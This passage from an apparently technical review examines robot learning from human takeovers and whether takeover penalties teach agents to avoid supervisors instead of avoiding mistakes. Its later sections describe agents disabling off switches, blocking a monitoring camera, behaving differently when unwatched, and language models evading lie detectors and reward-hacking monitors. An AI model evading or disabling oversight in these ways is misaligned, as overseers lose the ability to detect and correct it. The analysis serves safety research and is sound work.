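The tolerances of 5, 3 and 1 help explain why lenient supervisors leave so much undecided. A lander that hovers for one step, like the robot that stands still, loses only 1% of the value of its remaining reward. Ignoring fuel, supervisors with these tolerances therefore object only if that reward is worth more than 500, 300 and 100 points respectively. A successful landing can score as little as 200, so probably only the strictest supervisor would often object to hovering.

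The labels "low", "medium" and "high" informativeness are somewhat circular, however, because Pronovost and colleagues chose the tolerances by looking at how well RLIF performed with them. RLIF's poor performance when informativeness is "low" is therefore unsurprising. RIFT's performance at the same settings is better evidence, because the labels don't depend on it.

The results were similar for two other simulated robots. Half Cheetah has to run, and RIFT earned more reward than either the prior or RLIF with supervisor tolerances of both 10 and 5. Many of RIFT's episodes still contained a stop, but that measure is strict for a long task. If the chance of a stop is 0.1% per step, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one. Bipedal Walker has to walk on two legs and succeeds if it scores at least 300 points. RIFT also improved on the prior there, even when the stops were so uninformative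 that RLIF learned little from them.

The best value of ω depended on the supervisor. On Half Cheetah, 0.001 worked best with the more informative stops and 0.01 with the less informative ones. This makes sense because an agent has to rely more on its prior when the stops give it less information. The exact value was not critical. On the lander, any ω within a range of one or two orders of magnitude gave nearly the best performance, and on Bipedal Walker, 100 times the best value still worked well.

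### When the prior does not help

Pronovost and colleagues also constructed a case in which RIFT should fail. They trained the prior from scratch on the stop penalty alone instead of cloning demonstrations. This prior landed in about half of its attempts, much like the cloned prior in the main experiment, but RIFT did not do meaningfully better with it than RLIF. The agent could learn everything in this prior from the stops themselves. A prior's success rate is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. A weaker prior could be more helpful if the agent learns from it how to approach the ground and then learns from the stops to slow down.

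With a randomly initialised prior, RIFT did worse than an agent with no prior, even at the usual ω of 0.001. With a cloned prior and an ω of 100, the agent stayed close to the prior and did not improve.

The main experiments favoured RIFT because the demonstrations and the stops came from the same optimal policy, so the prior and the supervisor agreed about how to do the task. If one person demonstrates the task and another supervises the robot, the prior may pull the robot towards a technique that the supervisor keeps stopping.

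### Late and mistaken stops

In some of the experiments by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor reacts late, as a person would. The delay penalises the wrong actions and can also make the supervisor less informative. A supervisor who needs ten steps to react cannot stop a lander that hits the ground in six. Some crashes therefore never trigger a takeover, so policies that crash this way are among those with the fewest takeovers, along with policies that land or hover, even though the supervisor would have objected to the crashes.

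Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human supervisors tend to step in when progress stalls, so they may also be more informative than the simulated ones. A person might stop a lander that hovers for too long, even though no single step of hovering looks like a mistake.

Random mistakes are less harmful than they might seem, provided they are equally likely everywhere. Suppose the supervisor misses 5% of the actions that deserve a stop and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. The takeover frequency becomes

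0.05 + 0.9 × (frequency without mistakes)

This leaves the ranking of policies by number of takeovers unchanged, but the agent needs more data to detect the differences, and the penalty is 10% weaker relative to the prior. If the supervisor makes both kinds of mistake 40% of the time, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the prior counts five times as much relative to the stops as it would if the supervisor made no mistakes.

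Supervisor mistakes that depend on the situation can change which policy has the fewest takeovers. Suppose a nervous supervisor wrongly takes over on 1% of steps during the final approach, which lasts 20 steps, but never when the lander is hovering. Landing then averages 0.2 takeovers and hovering has none. Hovering alone now has the fewest takeovers, even though it fails the task. RIFT can partly resist this if its prior favours landing. With the 60/10/30 prior and an ω of 0.1, it would still land in about 45% of runs, down from 86% without the false takeovers (ignoring discounting). A lower ω would give the supervisor's mistakes more influence, and at 0.01 the lander would almost never land.

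## Does the method hold up when real people supervise?

The supervisors in those calculations follow fixed rules, apart from random mistakes. To see how real people supervise, Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots to supervise a simulated arm while it learned. Each supervised three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions. The arm learned with HIL-SERL, without a takeover penalty. Participants took control with a 3D mouse when they thought the arm was failing or making too little progress.

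### When people take over

For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and used its Q-values to judge the arm's actions. Compared with the best available action, the arm's actions had almost the same Q-values whether or not a person took over. This suggests that, unlike RLIF's simulated supervisor, people were not reacting to single bad actions. In the steps before a takeover, however, the value of the arm's state had levelled off or fallen. This was true of every participant and every task.

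Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested how well simple rules predict takeovers. One rule raises an alarm when the arm's action is much worse than the best one. The other raises an alarm when progress over the last k steps is too low:

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < threshold

A k of 9 and a threshold of −0.158 fit the human data best. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of takeover steps that the rule caught. The last two columns follow from precision, recall and the takeover rate of about 84 in every 1,000 steps.

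| Rule | Precision | Recall | Alarms per 1,000 steps | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 84 | 7 |
| Bad action | 0.11 | 0.45 | 331 | 38 |
| Poor progress | 0.18 | 0.61 | 290 | 51 |

The progress rule catches more takeovers with fewer alarms, but about five in six of its alarms are false. It may also have had the unfair advantage of being tuned on the test data, since Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both its tuning data and its test data as held out. The results are good evidence against the bad-action rule, but they don't explain most of the variation in when people take over.

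The fitted threshold also makes "stalled" slightly misleading. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, the value of a state is about 0.99ᵈ, where d is the number of steps the reference policy still needs. A fall of 0.158 means the arm is at least 17 steps further from success than it was nine steps earlier. Retreating at full speed for those nine steps would normally add only about nine, so the rule mainly detects sudden setbacks, such as a dropped can. A person who reacts a little late to a dropped can would produce the same pattern, so the study doesn't fully separate impatience with slow progress from a delayed reaction to one mistake.

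Reaction times also vary widely. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. The robots in the RLIF experiments receive ten commands a second, so 3.3 seconds would span 33 steps, which is too wide a spread for a fixed penalty window.

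Some takeovers even come before the mistake. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), point out that a person usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on a guess about what the robot will do. They model the decision as

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of taking over and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If c is 1 and the person expects to do better than the robot by 2, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If the person expects to do equally well, it is 16%. A robot that was about to move safely can still be overridden if the person expected something worse.

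Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten participants, who supervised a real arm that had to put a block through a matching hole. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on their earlier takeovers, and better than always predicting no takeover. However, it uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it misses people who deliberately wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include this model in their comparison, so it is unclear whether expectations or recent progress explain takeovers better.

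### What this means for penalising the last action

If takeovers mostly follow a run of poor progress, the last action, which RLIF penalises, is often no worse than the ones before it.

The penalty also spreads to those earlier actions, but the agent may be unable to observe what the person reacted to. Suppose a gripper hovers above a can for ten steps before the supervisor loses patience. The camera image is the same at every step, but only the tenth leads to a takeover. An agent that sees only the current image learns an average immediate reward of −0.1 for staying still. This discourages a one-step pause to line up the gripper as much as it discourages hovering.

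An agent that also observes the last ten steps can learn to distinguish a harmless short pause from a harmful long one. Korkmaz and Bıyık gave their simulated arms the current state and the previous three, which would be too few in this example.

A supervisor who takes over when progress is slow could also close the loophole that let the simulated lander hover. Suppose the supervisor takes over whenever the value of the state has risen by less than 0.05 in nine steps. Since the value cannot exceed 1, an agent can avoid every takeover only by completing the task within 20 such periods, or 180 steps.

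The rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted does not have this property. Hovering changes the value by 0, which is above the threshold of −0.158, so the rule treats a hovering robot like one making good progress. Their search included positive thresholds and periods of up to 32 steps, but a negative threshold fitted best. People may still have a second, slower trigger for long stalls that a single threshold cannot capture. It is therefore reasonable to hope that the loophole would close, but this has not been measured.

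The instructions that supervisors receive can also keep the loophole open. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, which introduces a method called SiLRI, gives operators a written procedure. Operators complete the first three to five episodes themselves. The first time the robot strays badly after that, they leave it alone until time runs out. If it strays twice at the same point, they step in earlier in the next episode, and after five failures in a row they demonstrate the whole task. The researchers had found that frequent takeovers for minor mistakes made the robot too reliant on help.

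SiLRI has no takeover penalty, so this procedure does not harm it. Under RLIF's rewards, however, the first bad deviation would earn 0, the same as a perfect run, so the reward would not show whether the supervisor approved.

### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how well people acted once they took control. They used Q-values to estimate the number of steps to success after the person's action and after the best action, then divided the first by the second. If the best action leaves 20 steps to go and the person's action leaves 60, the score is 3. Takeover actions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for full human demonstrations and 1 for the reference policy.

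These scores are more reliable as a ranking than as measures of lost time. They assume the reference policy resumes control after a single action, and one clumsy movement rarely adds 40 steps. High scores can come from states close to success, where a delay of one or two steps can double the score, or from errors in the learned Q-values.

A second measure scores each whole takeover by dividing the reduction in steps to success by the length of the takeover. If a person spends ten steps moving the arm from 40 steps away from success to 34, the score is 0.6. If the arm ends up 45 steps away, the score is −0.5. The reference policy would score about 1. In the study, 83.0% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% moved the arm away from success.

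Some of these may have been sensible detours. The people and the trained arm often solved the task differently, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides, and the measure favours the reference policy's approach. Even so, the corrections were often poor. The person's action had a higher Q-value than the arm's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. This is a problem for methods such as PACT, which assume that the person's first action is better than the one it replaces.

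Poor corrections are the situation that RLIF was designed for, however, so one might expect it to do well with these supervisors.

### RLIF with real supervisors

The method did not hold up in a second study, in which four people each supervised six learning methods on the cube and can tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. Training lasted 8,000 steps for the cube and 12,000 for the can. Neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned the tasks in that time. HG-DAgger made some progress but was limited by the quality of the corrections. The most successful method was Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues had designed themselves.

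They say that all methods used the same reward definitions unless otherwise stated, and that RLIF adds a negative reward before takeovers. RLIF therefore probably also received the reward for success, although they do not say so explicitly. If it did, the lack of a task reward cannot explain its failure.

The result contrasts sharply with RLIF's original robot experiments, which also had a human supervisor.

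| | Luo and colleagues | Teegavarapu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Peg insertion, cloth unfolding | Lifting a cube, moving a can |
| Robot | Real arm, camera images | Simulated arm, exact state |
| Episode length | At most 50 steps | About 400 steps for the longer task |
| Training | At most 12,000 steps for the peg | 8,000 and 12,000 steps |
| Supervisor | One expert user | Four participants |
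| Starting data | 5 suboptimal recordings | 10–20 demonstrations |
| Reward for success | No | Probably |
| Result for RLIF | 20 and 19 successes in 20 trials | Neither task learned |

The upper bound of 12,000 steps for the peg task assumes ten commands a second for the whole 20 minutes, so the true number is lower. The training budget was therefore similar, but it covered fewer episodes because each one was longer. Twelve thousand steps are enough for 240 episodes of 50 steps but only 30 episodes of 400.

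In a long task, discounting also shrinks the reward for success relative to the penalty for an early takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for success 400 steps away is discounted to 0.018. A penalty of 1 after 50 steps is discounted to 0.61, more than 30 times as much. If RLIF used its usual penalty here, avoiding an early takeover would have mattered far more at first than completing the task. But HIL-SERL, which uses no penalty, also failed, so the penalty was probably not the only obstacle.

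Other experiments also suggest that RLIF needs more data than a short session with a person provides. Korkmaz and Bıyık compared RLIF with MILE on four simulated tasks, using simulated people and about 15 episodes' worth of takeovers. RLIF matched MILE on peg insertion but was unreliable elsewhere. On a drawer-opening task, RLIF did worse than MILE even after receiving five expert demonstrations.

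Zhang and colleagues found more favourable results in simulation, where people decided when to take over but did not supply the corrections, and all methods received a reward for success. RLIF beat HIL-SERL by 23 percentage points on a box-pushing task, which suggests that the penalty can help even when its timing is inconsistent. RLIF did poorly on a real USB insertion task, where people also supplied the corrections. Zhang and colleagues think the operators took over late or inaccurately because they could not see the port well and the task required great precision.

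The researchers' own method, GAINS, keeps the penalty but learns the range of possible outcomes for each action, not just the average. To choose an action, it averages the worse outcomes and ignores the best. Suppose one action leads to a total reward of −1 half the time and 9 the other half, while another always leads to 3.5. The first has the higher average, 4, but the average of its worst 70% of outcomes is only about 1.9, so GAINS chooses the second. GAINS succeeded in 94% of tests on the box task, 44 points more than RLIF. When the researchers replaced the range of outcomes with a single estimate, the success rate fell clearly, so some of the improvement came from learning the range.

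Removing the task reward seems harder on real robots than in a driving simulator. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested HACO, the driving method with a graded takeover penalty and no task reward, on a real robot arm. The arm had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag. After training, it operated without human help.

| Success rate | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
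| HACO, no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HG-DAgger, imitation only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP*, marks the first step of each takeover | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HACO failed almost completely here, although it had completed 83% of test drives in the simulator. Mo and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing task reward, but the comparison does not isolate that cause because HACO also learns from corrections differently from the other methods. PVP*, a modified version of an existing method, assigns a fixed target value to the first step of each takeover and also uses the task reward.

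### A bonus for the correction

Q-OIL reverses RLIF's approach by giving a small bonus to each action the person takes, rather than penalising the robot's action before a takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues reason that even a clumsy correction usually points towards a part of the task worth exploring.

An ordinary learning algorithm would pass this bonus back to earlier actions, as RLIF does with its penalty, and so reward the mistake that caused the takeover. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and each human action earns a bonus of 0.025. A careful action that leads to success in 60 steps has a value of 0.55. A careless action leads to a 20-step takeover and then success after 80 steps in total. Its value is 0.45 without the bonus, but the discounted bonuses add another 0.45, raising it to 0.90, well above the value of the careful action.

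Q-OIL avoids this by training two sets of Q-values:

target for the task Q-value = r + γ × V_task(s′)

target for the optimistic Q-value = r + bonus + γ × V_task(s′)

Here V_task is the value of the next state under the task Q-values, which never include a bonus. The policy follows the optimistic Q-values. Since the bonus appears only at the step where the person acted, the careless action keeps its value of 0.45 and the policy still favors the careful one. The policy also learns to imitate the corrections, but with a low weight.

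Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With one set of Q-values, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, but with two sets it reached the goal. On the simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one set of Q-values got worse as the bonus grew.

They argue that the bonus does not distort the final policy, because the algorithm samples takeovers less often as they become rare. That seems slightly too strong. If only a person has ever tried a certain action in a state, that action's optimistic Q-value keeps the full bonus no matter how rarely the algorithm samples it. A bonus of 0.025 can therefore favour a human action that is up to 0.025 worse than the alternative. This distortion is small, and faster learning probably justifies it.

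The clearest test of the bonus comes from two tasks with a real two-armed robot. Q-OIL was compared with BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation and is the same as Q-OIL with a bonus of zero. Both methods corrected a pretrained vision-language-action model.

| | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack pocket, success | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
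| Pouring coffee beans, success | 30% | 70% |
| Same task, steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack figures come from 30 test episodes and the coffee figures from only ten. The difference of 15 successes on the backpack task is too large to be due to chance in testing, but with a single training run for each method, it could still reflect luck in training. Since both methods had a task reward, the results do not show whether a bonus could replace that reward. A robot that received only the bonus would be rewarded for continuing to provoke takeovers.

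The choice of simulated supervisor can hide such differences between methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their results with real people, then repeated the experiments with simulated supervisors that used the progress rule, the bad-action rule or random timing. Only the progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly. The bad-action rule favoured HG-DAgger, while random timing favoured HIL-SERL. A perfect match for six methods would be unlikely by chance, but the match covers only their order, and the human ranking came from four people and two tasks.

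### Should every takeover count the same?

Bıyık's objection to uniform penalties applies to the timing of takeovers as well as to the corrections. A person may stop a robot because it has just made an error or because one seems likely, and when they stop it shows how much risk they will accept.

The timing measurements support this objection. A penalty that is the same for late, mistaken and well-timed takeovers needs many repetitions before the differences average out. MILE is meant to learn more from each takeover by training the robot's policy together with a model of what the person expects the robot to do. It also learns from the steps where the person chose not to intervene. In the block task, one person supervised three runs per round, and the robot reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 runs. That comparison did not include RLIF, so the result does not show how a uniform penalty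 would have done with the same person.

SiLRI instead distinguishes states by how consistently people act in them. When hanging a decorative knot on a hook, people picked it up in much the same way each time but varied widely when trying to get it over the hook. SiLRI estimates this variation in each state and lets the robot depart further from the human actions where people vary more. In the policy's training objective, a learned weight λ gives imitation a share of λ / (1 + λ) and the Q-values the rest. Imitation therefore receives 75% when λ is 3 and 23% when λ is 0.3.

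SiLRI took an hour to learn the knot task but then succeeded consistently, while HIL-SERL never completed it without help. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. Between 50 and 60 minutes into training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, and its results depended more on who was supervising. With only one run per operator, this is limited evidence about the effect of operator skill, but it suggests that a method can use imperfect corrections without copying them all or reducing them to a penalty.

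OHP-RL treats a takeover as a preference. It stores both the person's action and the action that the robot had proposed, then trains the policy to move towards the first and away from the second. A learned gate decides how strongly to do this in each state. During training, the gate's target is

1 / (1 + e^(−A))

where A is the Q-value of the person's action minus that of the action the robot would choose now. If A is 1, the target is 0.73. If the two actions are equally good, it is 0.5. The person's influence therefore weakens as the robot improves, but it does not disappear even when the robot has caught up. In states from the robot's own experience, a separate training term pushes the gate towards zero.

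Without reinforcement learning on the task reward, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%, so the preferences were not enough on their own. Fixing the gate at 0.5, instead of varying the person's influence from state to state, lowered success to 76%.

Mo and colleagues also tested corrections that were safe but unhelpful. In the sandbag task, the supervisor normally guided the arm back towards a good path, but in this test only moved it away from danger. The success rate fell from 66% to 30% for SiLRI and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL. Methods that rely heavily on imitation, such as SiLRI, lose more when the corrections do not advance the task.

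None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a uniform penalty, because the richer methods also use a task reward, imitation or both. A more detailed signal is also not always better, as Xue and colleagues found with their preference-based reward. Bıyık is right that the penalty discards information, but that information helps only if the learning algorithm interprets it correctly.

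## Does the penalty teach an agent to avoid the mistake or the supervisor?

A takeover happens only if the agent does something objectionable and the supervisor notices, can reach the controls and chooses to use them. An agent can therefore reduce takeovers by behaving better. It can also switch to behaviour that the supervisor does not judge, like the lander that hovered or the Road Runner agent that died where its Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Or it can keep making the same mistakes but make takeovers less likely, for example by first moving out of the supervisor's sight. All three reduce takeovers, and the penalty alone does not favour better behaviour over the other two.

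### What a mistake is worth

Suppose a delivery robot gains 0.2 in task reward by cutting through a restricted area. The supervisor takes over with probability p, and a takeover carries a penalty of 1, so the mistake changes the robot's expected reward by 0.2 − p. At p = 0.5 the change is −0.3, and the robot does better by staying out. Whenever p is below 0.2, the mistake increases expected reward, for example by 0.1 at p = 0.1.

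Now suppose the robot can first drive behind a row of shelves, which lowers p from 0.5 to 0.05. The mistake is then worth 0.15. The detour doesn't help with the task, but it raises the robot's total reward as long as taking it loses less than 0.15 in reward.

Raising the penalty to 5 removes the robot's incentive to cut through, even behind the shelves, because the mistake then increases its total reward only if p is below 0.04. But a robot that is still learning also makes mistakes it cannot yet avoid, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to make them behind the shelves. Staying there reduces the expected penalty for each such mistake by 0.45 points when the penalty is 1 and by 2.25 when it is 5. RLIF creates the same incentive to hide, although mistakes there earn no task reward.

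The probability p can also change during training. If the supervisor watches less closely once takeovers become rare, p may fall below 0.2 just as the robot starts to look reliable. If the robot can detect whether anyone is watching, the average p no longer matters. A supervisor who is present half the time and catches every mistake while present has an average p of 0.5. That is enough to deter a robot that cannot tell when the supervisor is there, but one that can will make the mistake whenever it is alone and gain 0.2 each time.

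### Interruptions that leave no trace

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), wanted interruptions to have no lasting effect on what an agent learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it learns to stay indoors, although nobody objected to its work outside. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. This makes sense because they assume the reward is already correct, so an interruption adds no information about the task. A takeover penalty is meant to supply information that the reward lacks, so the agent must not ignore it. But the agent then gains by avoiding takeovers,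 however it does so.

### Which algorithms ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to a wider range of overrides and algorithms. In an ordinary task, the agent executes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). In their setting, the probability is

P_A(a | π, s)

which can depend on the whole policy π. For example, a supervisor may block an agent in one state because of what it would do in another. The reward depends only on the state and the executed action, so an override has no penalty of its own.

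Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. An agent with an adversarial state incentive gains by steering towards states where overrides restrict it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive gains by adjusting its policy to avoid triggering overrides, for instance by behaving well wherever the supervisor tests it.

Which of these incentives an algorithm has depends on the next action it uses to update a Q-value. Suppose the agent would choose a next action worth 10, but a supervisor always replaces it with one worth 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning uses the best available action, which gives a future value of 9. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose, which also gives 9. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the executed action, which gives only 1.8. If another route is worth 5, an agent trained with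 empirical Sarsa takes it, while agents trained with the other two continue toward the override. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, have both incentives.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in each. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

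| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy's policy passes the supervisor's check and then exploits the flaw, so it would look perfect if judged by the number of overrides. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because their failed attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

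They also used two small grids based on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the way to the goal leads through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent half the time, unless the agent has first pressed a button that disables the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not, although some virtual Sarsa runs wavered. In the other grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Here Q-learning and virtual Sarsa wrongly chose to drink, because they ignore damage to their own ability to act just as they ignore a supervisor's overrides.

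### Why the penalty removes this protection

RLIF's learning algorithm, like virtual Sarsa, assumes that the agent's own policy will choose the next action, so replacing the agent's actions would not be enough to teach it to avoid takeovers. But the −1 penalty can teach this, because it is part of the reward, and every reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward to train the agent.

In the off-switch grid, each step subtracts 1 point. If a takeover also subtracted 10 points, the 50% risk would lower the expected return by 5 points. Without discounting, Q-learning would then learn to press the button if the detour took fewer than five extra steps. Ending the episode at the takeover can have a similar effect, because the algorithm then attributes the lost reward to entering the cell. These predictions follow from the update rule, and Langlois and Everitt did not test them.

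An agent can learn to provoke takeovers, rather than become indifferent to them, when they are removed from its objective. Without the term that minimises takeovers, the car in *HAIM-DRL* provoked them by driving toward the edge of the road, as HACO's car had, and completed only 2% of its test drives.

### What trained agents have done

Agents have learned to disable a supervisor that ends their episodes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole, so the agent should score only once. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera's view and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a neural-network agent did this 91.5% of the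 time and completed the task as intended 7.7% of the time. A second point offsets the penalty for 100 steps and an episode lasts at most 50, so scoring twice raises the agent's total reward however many steps it takes.

Agents also learn to act differently when nobody is watching. In another grid from Leike and colleagues, an agent that takes a shortcut loses 30 points for crossing a certain tile, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can observe when. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) found in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that a standard deep Q-learning agent took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. If the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was present, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing the tile, so the shortcut would be worthwhile only if it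 saved more than 15 steps.

Experiments with language models provide more evidence about imperfect detection, although the penalty comes from a software detector rather than a human takeover. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the share of lies that a detector caught. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, deception increased sharply as this share fell. Below about 70%, the model gave deceptive answers to the vast majority of questions. As with overrides, the learning algorithm made a large difference, and deception increased much less with DPO, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers.

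The kinds of errors a detector makes matter, as well as how often it errs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time and erred at random, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. Random-error detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. The realistic detectors made systematic errors, which the model could learn to exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more but also increased the risk of evasion.

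The same reasoning applies to a person watching a robot. A supervisor who misses half of all mistakes at random catches them with probability p = 0.5 everywhere. One who catches every mistake except those in one corner of the room has a higher average p, but p is 0 in that corner. A robot that can choose where to make its mistakes can avoid the penalty by making them there.

The experiments with human operators described so far include no reports of a robot hiding from its operator or disabling the controls. That is weak evidence that a takeover penalty is safe in this respect, because many of these robots were fixed arms that trained for about an hour or less in front of the operator and had few ways to affect the supervision. People can also adapt, unlike the camera or the 2017 Blocker. An operator who notices that the robot keeps driving behind the shelves can start taking over when it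 heads there. So the evidence that agents disable or evade supervision comes from simple grids and software detectors, and the risk with human operators is still inferred from the incentive.

### Keeping attention outside the agent's influence

The most direct safeguard is to put the controls beyond the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop that the agent cannot tamper with. This would rule out the button in the off-switch grid, but it would not stop a robot from driving behind the shelves, where the off switch still works but nobody knows to use it.

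Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has an incentive to act as if someone were watching. In the delivery example, a reviewer could check a random 30% of the recordings from behind the shelves. If the reviewer recognises every mistake, p is at least 0.3 there, and cutting through no longer increases the robot's expected reward. The reviewer can add the penalty to the stored data afterwards, but a late penalty does not prevent the harm. The robot must also have no way of telling which recordings the reviewer will check.

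Unwatched steps need separate treatment, because giving them a reward of 0 would rate an unseen mistake as highly as perfect behaviour. The designer can leave these steps out of the training data, but then the agent learns nothing from them. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that this limit is unavoidable, because training can score only observed behaviour, so its data cannot distinguish an agent that always complies from one that complies only when someone might be watching. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that training on supervised episodes alone could widen the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour in a specially prepared language model, though mostly not in a control model.

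Another approach is to change what counts as a gain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives an example in which a person is standing on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the path. The proposed agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. A designer could treat the supervisor's attention in the same way, scoring every mistake with a p of 0.5, even behind the shelves, so that the detour would lose its value. This requires a model of what the supervisor would otherwise have seen, and it does not stop the agent from exploiting an absence that it did not cause.

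Opryshko and colleagues instead filter the training data. Their agent starts with experience from episodes in which the supervisor was always present. When a later reward differs from what it predicts, the agent compares two short trial updates, one with the new transition and one without. It discards the transition if learning from it would lead to a worse policy according to its current estimates. The agent therefore discards transitions in which it crosses the tile without a penalty, because its estimates still include that penalty. Over ten runs, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method needs trustworthy experience to start with.

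MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, removes the incentive to plan ahead against the supervisor by training the agent on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Blocking the camera brings no reward at that step, and the second point comes too late to be included. Heath reports that the neural-network agent never blocked the camera and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and the overseer must judge the action without relying on its outcome.

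That restriction conflicts with the main advantage of a takeover penalty, which is that it spreads back to earlier decisions. The gain from blocking a camera spreads back in the same way. With MONA, the car approaching the truck would learn to ease off at thirty metres only if the overseer approved of it there, before anything had gone wrong, which requires more foresight from the overseer than braking at the last moment. Learned models could supply the approval, but when Heath tried this in short training runs, the best agent never cheated but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.
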